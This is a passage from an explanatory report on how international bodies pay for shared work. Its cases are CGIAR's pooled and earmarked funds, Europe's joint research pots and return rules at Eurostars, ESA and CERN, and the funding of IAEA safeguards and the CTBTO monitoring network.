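Nutrition was popular with donors, so it received little from the pool, while livestock and fish received a lot. A donor that assigns another $1 million to nutrition may only free $1 million of pooled money for other programmes. An earmark does increase a programme's budget when the programme has no pooled money left to withdraw, or when managers choose not to offset the earmark. Donors assigned $3.6 million more to climate work than in 2025, and managers withdrew only $0.3 million of pooled money from it, so its budget grew while most others shrank.

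Genebanks show why long-term work needs the pool. Staff must keep the seeds cold and periodically regrow them, indefinitely, and a sample may go unused for decades before a breeder needs it. The traditional rice behind Swarna-Sub1 was one such sample. Few donors want to assign money to cold storage, and about three-quarters of the genebanks' central budget comes from Window 1.

Fowler and Coffey, who lead two organisations that promote agricultural research, want donors to give at least 75 per cent of their regular contributions as general support. They argue that short projects leave scientists chasing grants and allow a centre's basic functions to decay. General support for a single centre would count towards their target, and would free scientists from narrow projects without pooling money across the system. They also blame CGIAR's leaders for spreading the work too thinly, over five "impact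 areas" that cover 13 concepts. In a review published by CGIAR, its independent science advisers wrote that the One CGIAR research strategy seemed aimed at funders and "should not be a pitch for investment". A central strategy can follow donors' wishes even if no donor has earmarked the money.

### Who pays the overheads

CGIAR's central organisation spent $57.4 million in 2024, according to accounts CGIAR (2025) submitted to its Council. The 2 per cent charge on Window 3 and bilateral money raised only $10.6 million of this. Window 1 supplied $24.3 million beyond its own 2 per cent charge, up from $14.3 million in 2023.

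The 2026 budget has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the $104.1 million in Window 1, research programmes receive $84.5 million, and almost all of the rest pays for central staff, governance and independent evaluation. A donor that gives to the pool loses nearly a fifth of its contribution to central costs, while one that earmarks loses 2 per cent and benefits from the same strategy, audits and evaluations. Donors that earmark are therefore free-riding on those that pool, which gives every donor a reason to leave the pool. Based on the budget's figures, a uniform charge of about 5 per cent on all contributions would cover the central costs without drawing on Window 1.

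Mendes (2025), in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, warns that keeping the charge at 2 per cent could use up the Window 1 money. The working group recommended a new policy for Windows 1 and 2 and new Window 3 projects from 2027, and for bilateral grants from 2028. Some donors' rules limit the overheads they can pay, so agreement may be difficult.

Earmarking also adds work inside the centres, because each grant has its own terms and reports. The cost of this work is hard to see in the accounts. Indirect costs rose slightly, from 15.8 per cent of the centres' spending in 2019 to 16.8 per cent in 2023, even though the pooled share of the Trust Fund was growing. Pooling may still save scientists' time, which that figure would not include.

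### Ten dollars for every dollar

The best-known estimate of CGIAR's value comes from *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020), which calculated that about $60 billion of spending over five decades, in present value, had returned roughly $600 billion in benefits. Most of the gain came from higher yields of staple crops.

Alston, Pardey and Rao collected all the studies they could find that estimated returns to CGIAR research or to public agricultural research by low- and middle-income countries. These studies mostly reported annual rates of return, which the economists converted into benefit-cost ratios on common assumptions and then combined statistically. The journal version, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2021), describes two checks. One reviewed nine studies that each reported very large benefits. The other started from the growth in agricultural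 productivity and estimated how much of it research had caused. Both gave a benefit-cost ratio of about 10 to 1.

The assumptions matter because research takes years to produce benefits. In a hypothetical case, a centre spends $1 million today on a variety that gives farmers an extra $300,000 a year for 20 years, starting in the tenth year. Those benefits are worth $2.4 million today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and $3.4 million at 3 per cent. In an interview for Welthungerhilfe's *Sinkende Ausgaben für Agrarforschung gefährden Ernährungssicherheit*, Philip Pardey, one of the three economists, says that governments tend to be impatient with such delays.

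An average of published studies will probably be too high, because economists are more likely to study a variety that spread widely than one that farmers ignored. The nine large studies don't remove this bias by themselves, because the economists chose them for their large benefits. But successes in research are rare, and if a handful of varieties produced $600 billion of benefits, the ratio of benefits to costs for the whole system would still be 10 to 1 even if everything else had failed. An advocacy group for agricultural research commissioned the 2020 report, *The Magic of CGIAR Research*, according to its foreword. That is a reason to read the method closely, though the economists later published the work in an academic journal.

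Attribution is the harder problem. Suppose an international centre spends $2 million and national institutes spend $8 million developing a flood-tolerant rice that brings farmers $100 million. The centre's benefit-cost ratio is 50 to 1 if it gets all the credit, but 10 to 1 if credit is divided in proportion to spending. Even the lower ratio may be too generous if national breeders would have produced a similar variety five years later, because the centre then deserves credit only for the harvests gained in those five years.

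Even if these objections lowered the ratio considerably, CGIAR could still be an excellent investment. But the estimate is an average over past work, mostly on staple crops, so it does not show what the next dollar for a newer programme would achieve. It also does not measure the value of pooling, because centres earned these returns with a changing mix of general and earmarked money, and nobody knows what they would have achieved with a different mix.

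### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

CGIAR expected to grow in 2025. Funders had pledged $890 million at the UN climate conference in December 2023, and CGIAR planned to raise $4 billion over the three years from 2025. But aid from rich countries fell by nearly a quarter in 2025, and American aid by nearly 60 per cent, according to preliminary OECD figures reported by Food Tank (2026). The Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026) reports that the US Agency for International Development had been a major supporter of farm research worldwide, and that many studies stopped or shrank when it withdrew.

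CGIAR (2024) reported to its Council that the budget for Windows 1 and 2 was $383 million in 2024. CGIAR planned to spend $344 million in 2025 but expected to have spent only $264 million by the end of the year. For 2026 it budgeted $221 million, of which $202 million is new money. That is little more than donors gave in 2020, before the successful campaign for pooled funding, and it will buy less.

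Managers responded by concentrating on 57 countries instead of more than 100. These are the countries where they want farmers to benefit, though the research may take place elsewhere. Crop breeding lost 40 per cent of its money from the two windows, the largest cut the rules allowed. Donors assigned it $7.7 million less, and managers took away another $6.7 million of pooled money. Breeding has the strongest record of returns, so the decision to cut it depends heavily on forecasts that other programmes will achieve more by 2040.

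The 2026 budget may prove optimistic as well. When CGIAR prepared it, funders had paid or confirmed in writing only about $85 million of the $202 million. Finance staff reduced the expected amounts for the rest by 5 to 15 per cent to allow for exchange-rate changes and unpaid pledges. In 2025, spending fell 23 per cent short of the budget.

The centres' other grants give them some protection, but not enough. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, a merger of two centres, received $67.2 million from pooled programmes and $112.3 million from other projects in 2024, according to its *Alliance Finances*. In 2025 it spent $11 million more than it received, and its reserves fell from 110 days of spending to 86. The United States has renewed its support for one centre, CIMMYT, with a $40 million award for work that includes drought-tolerant maize and wheat.

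To draw donors back to the pool, Mendes and the working group proposed new rules for the System Council. Every funder whose average contribution passed a threshold would get a seat, with weights that reward pooled money. A funder could also qualify by pledging for at least three years. The rules would tie influence more closely to payment, whereas donors and recipients have equal votes in the ozone fund.

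## European research funds and the rule that money returns to contributors

CGIAR's donors earmark money for the topics and countries they want to support. Governments that pay for joint research in Europe are often concerned instead with how much of their money comes back to their own laboratories and firms. A return rule guarantees that a share of it does, regardless of who benefits from the research.

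National governments still control most of Europe's public research money. Hünermund and Licht (2016), in *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*, put their share at 87 per cent in 2014. In a joint call, several funding agencies invite proposals from cross-border teams, and a single panel of experts ranks the proposals. This lets researchers in different countries work together while their governments keep control of the money.

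### Three ways to pay for a joint call

In a real common pot, every country pays into one budget, which funds proposals in order of rank until the money runs out. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, a guide for organisers of joint calls, points out that agencies joining such a pot must accept that they may pay researchers in other countries. In a virtual common pot, the agencies share the ranking but each pays only its own country's researchers, so a project can go ahead only if every partner's agency still has money. Mixed forms put part of the money, often a contribution from the European Union, into a shared budget and leave the rest with the national agencies.

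In a hypothetical call, Austria, Belgium and Croatia each set aside €3 million, and every partner in a project needs €1 million.

| Rank | Partners | Real pot | Virtual pot | Virtual pot with €2 million from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two Austrian, one Belgian | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | Austrian, Croatian | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | Austrian, Belgian | Funded | Skipped | Funded |
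| 4 | Austrian, Croatian | Funded | Skipped | Funded |
| 5 | Belgian, Croatian | – | Funded | Funded |
| 6 | Belgian, Croatian | – | Funded | – |

The real pot spends its €9 million on the four best projects. Austrian researchers receive €5 million, although Austria paid in only €3 million, and Belgium and Croatia get back €2 million each. The virtual pot prevents this transfer. It also spends €9 million, but Austria's budget runs out after the second project, so the third and fourth go unfunded and the money goes to the two weakest projects instead. The Belgian and Croatian partners in the skipped projects miss out on grants even though their own countries can still pay.

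In the last column, the agencies use the EU's €2 million for the Austrian partners in the third and fourth projects, which leaves Belgium and Croatia enough for the fifth. A real pot of €11 million would fund the same five projects, but here no country has paid for another's researchers. If the agencies split the €2 million equally instead, each would have €3.67 million, too little for a fourth partner. They would fund the same projects as they would without the EU money and leave that money unspent.

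About 80 per cent of Europe's joint programmes used virtual pots, according to a 2012 count that Hünermund and Licht cite. A virtual pot prevents transfers between countries and removes the temptation for a country to cut its own budget and rely on its neighbours'. Governments also do not have to change laws that may stop their agencies from paying foreigners.

### Eurostars and the ERA-NET calls

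Eurostars supports small and medium-sized firms that do research with partners in other countries. Its first phase ran from 2008 to 2013 in 33 countries. Public funding came to €472 million, of which the EU supplied €100 million, according to the European Commission's *Final evaluation of the Eurostars Joint Programme (2008-2013)* (2015).

Experts scored each proposal from 0 to 600, and a grant required at least 400. In *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production*, Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens studied a sample of proposals that included academic partners and found that only some of the projects scoring between 400 and 520 received money. The higher-scoring projects all received money because they came first in the ranking, when every country still had funds left.

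These gaps allowed economists to compare firms that received grants with firms whose equally good projects went unfunded because the national budget had run out. In *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, Hünermund and Czarnitzki (2019) found that the grants had no average effect on jobs or sales, but did help firms with high-quality projects. They calculated that a real pot would have created 53 per cent more jobs and led to 48 per cent higher sales.

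The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Hünermund and Licht, using an earlier version of the research, reported that each job cost 27 per cent more under the virtual pot, whereas the 2019 figures imply a difference of about 53 per cent. Both calculations assume that countries would have contributed as much to a real pot, which defenders of return rules doubt.

A mixed pot might have avoided most of the loss. Czarnitzki and Hünermund's *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies* gives preliminary figures from 2015 for the grant cost per new job: €54,679 under the virtual pot, €41,847 under a real one, and €42,746 with half the budget in each. The mixture thus captured more than nine-tenths of the saving. Eurostars instead used the EU's contribution to top up the national budgets.

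Virtual pots also cause delays, because each agency signs contracts with its own researchers under its own procedures. In the first round, the target was six months between the application deadline and the contract, but firms waited an average of 11.8 months, with a range of 5.3 to 26.8. The average fell from 435 days in a 2009 round to 282 days in 2012, still more than nine months. That is long for a programme that expects firms to have a product ready for sale within two years of finishing the research. One late contract can also hold up the other partners. The independent evaluators thought the differences between countries called "the whole system into question".

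Eurostars' success rate fell from 42 per cent in 2008 to 17 per cent in 2013 as applications grew faster than funding. The return rule was probably not the main cause, because most applicants would have been rejected even if the money had been fully pooled.

In the second phase, from 2014 to 2020, participation closely followed the size of national budgets, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)436* (2024). More than half of the participating small research firms came from nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A small national budget could also make a country's firms unattractive as partners. Hünermund and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because applicants could not see how budgets compared with demand.

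National agencies brought in firms that might have found a central European programme too distant and complicated. SwissCore's *Evaluating the Eurostars programme* reports that about half of the participants in the programme's second phase were new to European funding, and that around 30 per cent of the small firms had never worked with a foreign partner. A fund could keep this advantage without a return rule by paying national agencies to advise applicants.

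Organisers have several ways to reduce the number of skipped projects. Under the EU's ERA-NET scheme, national agencies run joint calls on a subject. In the scheme's later version, the EU paid up to 33 per cent of the cost. In a survey by ERA-LEARN (2015), 66 per cent of the networks that responded had put some of this money into a "balancing" pot, as in the last column of the example. Some also limited how many proposals an applicant could join, or asked countries to increase their budgets once the first stage had shown where demand was high.

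The EU gives them a strong reason to make this effort. If a call skips a project, the Commission calculates its contribution only on the projects ranked above the gap, according to ERA-LEARN's *Funding of projects*. In the example, the virtual pot would receive EU money for two of its four projects. If a partner's country has run out of money, Hungary's research office allows the partner to take part unfunded or the team to replace it (NRDI Office's *Joint programmes*). This can rescue the project, though the team that does the work may differ from the one the panel rated highly.

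Eurostars has moved towards funding applications on merit. Its experts now sort applications into six groups, and those in the top group receive funding automatically, according to Eureka's *Evaluation and monitoring*. Applications in the next group still depend on whether national money is available.

### Geographical return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) applies a return rule to industrial contracts. Its members owe contributions to its science programme according to national income, but they choose how much to pay towards most other programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation. Under "geographical return", or geo-return, ESA compares what each country's firms receive with what its government pays:

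Return coefficient = share of the weighted value of contracts ÷ share of contributions

The weights favour technologically interesting work, so ESA can't satisfy a country with construction and catering contracts alone. Suppose a country provides 4 per cent of contributions, and its firms win €36 million of the €1 billion in weighted contracts. Its share of contracts is 3.6 per cent, so its coefficient is 0.90. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of a target. To reach it, the country's firms would need another €3.2 million of the €1 billion. ESA measures the ratio over several years, so contracts do not have to match contributions in every project.

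The rule restricts the prime contractor, the company that leads a project. For example, a prime contractor might buy an antenna for €12 million from a firm in an underserved country, even though the best supplier offers one for €10 million. The firm has little reason to lower its price if it knows that the project needs a supplier from its country. Prime contractors have often had to limit their choice of subcontractors in this way, and critics blame the practice for manufacturing delays, according to Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024). According to a European Commission report quoted in *ESA is reviewing its geo-return policy*, the rule causes economic inefficiency that makes the European space industry less competitive.

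ESA's director general nevertheless described geo-return as "fundamental" in 2025, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. Governments can tell their taxpayers that the money supports jobs at home, and countries with young space industries can build up firms that would otherwise lose to established German, French and Italian competitors. In *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, Eurospace, the industry's trade association, accepts the need for faster purchasing but also wants to protect the investments of these "emerging" members. If the country with the €12 million antenna withdrew a €12 million contribution after its firm lost the contract, choosing the cheaper supplier would save the programme €2 million but lose it €12 million in funding.

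Members work hard to raise their coefficients. The UK Space Agency's *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* credits the agency with a "concerted and successful effort" to raise the United Kingdom's return. But the coefficients measure shares of a total, so one country's can rise only if others' fall, and much of this effort is wasted from the point of view of the whole membership.

ESA has sought to keep contracts tied to contributions without dictating who works with whom. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* describes the "fair contribution" arrangement ESA proposed for that challenge, a competition to develop new rocket companies. Companies choose their partners first, and governments then adjust their contributions to match the work their firms have won. In the antenna example, the prime contractor would buy the €10 million model,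 and ESA would ask the supplier's government to pay more and the other government to pay less. This should lower prices, but it also leaves ESA with a financial risk, because a government whose firms win more work than expected may be unwilling or unable to pay more. ESA also proposed revising its general policy, with members to vote on the revision at their ministerial meeting in November 2025.

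### CERN and the Human Frontier Science Program

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, separates payments from contracts more clearly. Several proposals for an international AI laboratory take it as their model. Its members owe assessed contributions in proportion to their net national income, and they cannot reduce these payments even if their firms have had a bad year. The scale for 2018 used incomes from 2013 to 2015 (CERN). In 2026 Germany pays 20.4 per cent of the members' contributions, France pays 13.0 per cent, or 159.7 million Swiss francs, and Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, or 2.1 million (CERN).

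CERN still tracks which countries receive its contracts. It divides each member's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, and describes a country as "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1.00 (CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*). On larger purchases, a firm from a poorly balanced country that bids close to the lowest price can win the contract by matching it. CERN pays the lowest price either way, but the rule may raise that price, because firms from well-balanced countries have less reason to bid very low if a rival can match them.

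Bastianin and Del Bo studied which companies became suppliers to CERN's largest accelerator. They found that technology had a strong influence, that the purchasing rules also mattered, and that French and Swiss firms had an additional advantage. CERN's site crosses the French-Swiss border, so some of that advantage may reflect the convenience of a nearby supplier.

The Human Frontier Science Program has no comparable return rule for its grants. Japan proposed the program in 1987, and governments set it up in Strasbourg in 1989 to support basic research in the life sciences. It funds collaborations between laboratories in different countries and helps young scientists work abroad. In 2022 it had 15 members, including the United States, Japan and the European Commission, and chose its awards for scientific excellence and creativity (Human Frontier Science Program, *Facts & Figures*, 2022).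 Researchers from any country can take part, with some restrictions for those from non-member countries (SNSF, *Human Frontier Science Program*). A government may therefore contribute for years while most of its money goes to scientists in other countries.

A recent review by the consultancy Prognos and the research data company Digital Science found that the programme supports original, high-risk research that would be difficult to fund nationally or through agreements between two countries, according to the Human Frontier Science Program (2026). The programme commissioned the review and wrote this account of it, so some caution is sensible. Twenty-eight of its award holders later won Nobel Prizes, but a fund that selects outstanding scientists should expect some of them to win even without its money. Neither the review's finding nor the number of prizes shows how much worse the programme's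 choices would have been under a return rule.

### Whether return rules pay for themselves

Eurostars provides the best evidence that return rules lower quality, because economists could compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones. It used a virtual pot, in which each country pays for its own participants. If the 2019 estimate is right, a real pot, which funds the best projects regardless of country, could have created as many jobs with about a third less money. The cut might have been even larger, since a smaller real pot would drop its weakest projects first. But the estimate concerns small firms, and jobs and sales are poor measures of basic research.

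The evidence that return rules raise contributions is weaker. ESA's members pledged about €22 billion in November 2025, 31 per cent more than in 2022, or 17 per cent after inflation (ESA). Geographical return cannot easily explain the increase, because it also applied in 2022. The war in Ukraine and Europe's temporary dependence on foreign rockets are more likely reasons, and Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget* mentions both. The popularity of virtual pots shows that governments prefer to pay their own researchers, but they might still contribute to a real pot if they had no alternative.

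CERN shows that governments will pay large sums for many years without a guaranteed return, at least when a treaty fixes their shares and none of them could afford the machine alone. Matching money may also persuade them to contribute. ERA-NET calls with an EU top-up attracted more countries than ordinary calls and had an average budget of €19 million, compared with €7 million, according to ERA-LEARN's *The ERA-NET scheme from FP6 to Horizon 2020*. Even if the EU supplied a third of the €19 million, the countries still contributed nearly €13 million themselves. But the EU may have chosen subjects that governments already wanted to fund, in which case its money had less effect than these figures suggest.

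It is harder to judge whether ESA would gain or lose by giving up its rule, because the agency has always applied some form of it and there is no similar group of governments that paid without it. The launcher challenge could provide the first comparison, if governments are willing to pay for work that companies have already divided among themselves.

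## How the IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organization pay for verification

Two organisations in Vienna raise money much as CERN does, whose members owe fixed shares regardless of what their firms win in contracts, but their work can embarrass the governments that pay for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Most countries accept these checks, called safeguards, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. Both need steady money, because missed measurements cannot be made later, and they need it to come from sources other than the country under inspection.

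### Who owes what at the IAEA

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, most of which its 180 members must pay. Verification accounts for €171.4 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the rest pays for nuclear safety, the use of nuclear techniques in medicine and farming, and administration. A board of 35 governments proposes the budget, and a conference in which every member has one vote approves it. Much of the bargaining happens before the board proposes the budget. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, staff prepare their estimates with an informal sense of what the Geneva Group, a group of large contributors, will accept.

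The IAEA derives each member's base rate from the United Nations scale. The United States pays 22 per cent at the UN but has a base rate of 25 per cent at the IAEA. The 21 members with the lowest rates pay 0.001 per cent each. The agency multiplies every other member's UN rate by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100 per cent.

It then splits the bill in two. For 2026, the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts the safeguards part at €172.4 million and everything else at €266.6 million, counting a dollar as a euro. Members pay their base rate on the second part. On the first, poorer members have long paid less, under an arrangement called shielding:

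- Shielded member: payment = *k* × *b* × *S*
- Unshielded member: payment = *m* × *b* × *S*

Here *S* is the safeguards bill, *b* is the member's base rate and *k* is the fraction of its normal share that a shielded member pays. The agency sets *m* so that the payments add up to *S*. Suppose poorer members' base rates total 30 per cent, and they pay a fifth of their normal share of a €100 million bill. They then pay €6 million, and the richer members pay €94 million instead of €70 million, so *m* is 1.34.

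Shielding once covered most members whose income per head was below a third of the average for the 15 richest. Many of them had no reactors to inspect and could see safeguards as a service to richer countries' security, although they too are safer if their neighbours do not build bombs. The extra cost fell on a fairly small group of other members. In the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000), members agreed to end shielding in stages, over 7 to 25 years depending on income. Only countries that are, or were in 2000, among the least developed still get a discount, and in 2026 they pay 88 per cent of their normal share.

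| Member | Base rate | Safeguards | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed country at the minimum | 0.001% | €1,517 | €2,666 | €4,183 |
| Middle-income country, no longer shielded | 1% | €1.72 million | €2.67 million | €4.39 million |
| United States | 25% | About €43 million | €66.6 million | About €110 million |

The remaining discount costs other members little. UN rules cap a least developed country's rate at 0.01 per cent, and even 45 countries paying that maximum would together save only about €93,000 a year.

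### Dues instead of inspection fees

Under this formula, a country's dues do not depend on how much inspection it needs. A member with a base rate of 1 per cent owes €1.72 million for safeguards whether inspectors spend €200,000 or €8 million on its plants. If they spend another €1 million there and the budget grows to cover it, that member's dues rise by only €10,000. Under a system of fees, it would pay the full €1 million, so it would have a financial reason to argue against every additional visit, and the agency would have a reason to keep a large customer happy. Credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated, faced this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, and it is also relevant to who should pay the evaluators of AI models.

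Fees are arguably fairer, because a country that chooses to build dozens of reactors creates work that others otherwise have to pay for. In 1990 an IAEA paper listed possible factors for a new formula, including the number of a country's nuclear plants and the days inspectors spent there. The categories that members adopted ten years later use income instead, so some countries with no nuclear industry subsidise others that have a large one. However, this arrangement gives inspectors some independence from the people they inspect.

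The IAEA's largest contributors are also countries where it inspects relatively little. The United States and China together supply 45 per cent of its budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times article by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads. The NPT recognises both countries as nuclear-weapon states and exempts them from the inspections it requires of others, although both have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. A country under suspicion therefore can't do much damage by withholding its dues, unlike the United States or China.

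Dues also do not prevent other kinds of interference. Countries can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones assigned to it.

### More work, late payments and a frozen budget

In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites, and the amount of material and number of facilities they cover keep growing, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Twenty countries have joined the agency in the past ten years, but its budget has not kept pace with the growing workload. Carlson and Tilemann trace this to the Geneva Group, which in the 1980s began to insist that UN bodies' budgets rise no faster than prices, and later that they not rise at all.

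The secretariat had proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that would keep up with inflation. Members agreed instead to freeze the budget at its 2025 level in euros, €51 million less than proposed over the two years. If prices rise by 3.8 per cent a year, as the proposal assumed, the €171.4 million for verification in 2027 will buy what €159 million bought in 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warns that repeated freezes "will not be sustainable over time" and notes that the agency is legally obliged to carry out inspections. The EU still supported the freeze for the sake of consensus.

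Payments also arrive late. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) described a "serious liquidity situation" in November 2025. By June 2026 more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for the year, and the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August (European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026)). In September Carlson and Tilemann singled out the United States and China for paying increasingly late and called the delays "bullying behaviour".

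The penalty for not paying is mild. A member loses its vote only once it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay many months late without penalty. Grossi has shown some understanding for governments that withhold money. In August 2026, while campaigning to become UN secretary-general, he said of American payments to the UN that dues were an obligation, but that he did not find it "illogical" for a dissatisfied country to hold them back (TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*).

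The secretariat has proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would cover a short delay in payments but not a year without the largest payer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also relies on dues, ran short of money in 2026 despite having a reserve. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed, and the OPCW had used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November. The organisation's head planned to suspend operations in December, including visits to Syria partly funded by voluntary contributions.

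### What governments pay for voluntarily

The IAEA planned to spend €758.9 million in 2026, far more than its regular budget. Technical cooperation, which helps countries with projects such as cancer treatment and water management, accounts for €129.1 million. Another €187.6 million is for activities and equipment that the agency considers necessary but its regular budget does not cover, so it asks donors to fund them.

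The IAEA may not receive all the voluntary money it plans for. It expected voluntary contributions and a small capital budget to make up 43 per cent of its funds for 2024 and 2025, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. In 2025, voluntary contributions were 34.7 per cent of revenue (about €246 million), down 5.1 per cent from the year before (Group of 77 (2026)). The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that some of the planned work had no donor.

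Technical cooperation mostly produces local benefits, while safeguards protect countries beyond the one under inspection. In effect, the IAEA's members fund the global benefit through compulsory dues and most of the local benefit through voluntary contributions. Many developing countries object because they accepted inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Indonesia argued in the mid-1990s that members should finance both activities on the same basis. In May 2026 the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, was still asking for "sufficient, assured and predictable" money for technical cooperation. The Technical Cooperation Fund's target for 2027 is €98 million, and each member has an expected share but no obligation to pay it.

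Nuclear security, which means protecting material and plants from theft and sabotage, is an exception to the pattern. Stolen plutonium could threaten people anywhere, yet the IAEA pays for much of this work from the Nuclear Security Fund, a voluntary fund set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments regard guarding their own plants as a national responsibility, which may explain why they have been slow to fund the work from the regular budget. The EU considers nuclear security too dependent on donors. Carlson and Tilemann add that voluntary funding can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities and make its work look less neutral. The same governments that hold down the regular budget often pay extra for programmes they consider vital, which gives them more control than paying higher dues would.

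### The uranium bank

The IAEA also received one large private gift, for a reserve of reactor fuel. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, and a country that fears losing its foreign supply may build its own enrichment plant, which could later make material for weapons. Countries would have less need for such plants if they could turn to an international reserve when politics interrupted their supply.

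In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million for such a reserve, with financial backing from the investor Warren Buffett. The offer required the IAEA to agree to establish the reserve and governments to contribute another $100 million, in money or uranium, within two years. The United States promised about $50 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and Norway $5 million. These promises fell short of the target, so the foundation extended its deadline. The European Union then offered up to €25 million, and in March 2009 Kuwait pledged $10 million, which took the total past $100 million.

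Making a foundation's contribution conditional on governments raising the rest changes what each government gains by paying. In a hypothetical case, a reserve costs $150 million and five governments each value it at $24 million, or $120 million together, so they won't build it themselves. A foundation offers $50 million if they raise the other $100 million. If each pays $20 million, each comes out $4 million ahead. A government can't get a free ride by refusing, because the other four would then each have to pay $25 million for something they value at $24 million. They would give up, and the foundation would keep its money. Contributing early also carries little risk, since governments can make their pledges conditional and keep their money if the total falls short.

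A conditional pledge works only if every large payment is needed to meet the condition. If each of the five governments valued the reserve at $40 million, any four would be willing to pay $25 million each, and the fifth could stay out. Governments must also believe that the foundation will withdraw its offer if they miss the deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative made this threat less credible by extending its deadline, although keeping the original date would probably have lost the reserve. The method suits a single purchase better than annual running costs, because a foundation can't easily threaten to cancel something that already exists.

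Nobody can be sure that the condition brought in the government money. The United States paid about half of it and had its own reasons to discourage new enrichment plants. Kuwait's pledge fits that explanation best, because its $10 million released $50 million from the foundation.

Agreeing on the rules took longer than raising the money. The IAEA board approved the reserve in December 2010, with several developing countries abstaining because they worried about their right to enrich uranium. The storage building in Kazakhstan opened in 2017, and about 90 tonnes of uranium arrived in 2019. The $150 million should cover about 20 years of operation. The reserve appears never to have had a customer, which is normal for insurance against a rare event but makes its effect on countries' plans hard to judge. Such gifts are unusual for the IAEA. *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report*,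 published by World Nuclear News, describes a working group's finding that the agency had little experience of raising money from private donors.

### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Altogether, 187 countries have signed and 178 have ratified, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

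Governments began paying for verification without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In November 1996 the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission to prepare the monitoring system and agreed to share the cost according to the UN scale. Countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty, such as the United States, therefore owe dues too. Building the network cost roughly $1 billion, and the commission's budget is now about $130 million a year.

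The plan provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record ground tremors, others detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases. By June 2025 the commission had installed 301 stations and certified 292 (CTBTO, 2025). Eighty-nine countries host the facilities, according to a Philippine statement, *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2025).

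The commission pays to run most of the network, but host countries operate the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, many of which were already used for earthquake research. Under the treaty, a country that builds or upgrades a station at its own expense can deduct the cost from its annual dues, up to half the total. The ozone fund has a similar allowance for bilateral projects, but under the treaty the project must be part of a network that all parties have already agreed on.

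Stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to all signatories, so small countries receive the same information as large contributors. The centre reports where and when an event happened and how strong it was, but leaves governments to decide whether it was a nuclear test. This protects the secretariat from some political pressure, though a government without seismologists has to rely on others to interpret the data. The data also have local uses, such as tsunami warnings, which give hosts another reason to keep stations working.

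The monitoring system has had six North Korean nuclear tests to detect. The first, in October 2006, was small, and only part of the network was running, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that scientists linked to the test. Sixty-one seismic stations recorded the 2009 test, and 94 recorded the one in February 2013. The number rose partly because the explosions were larger and partly because the network had grown. Seismic records can show that an explosion took place, but the best proof that it was nuclear is radioactive traces, which must leak out and be carried by wind to a station. The network found none after the 2009 test, and it took 55 days after the 2013 test for a station in Japan to detect xenon.

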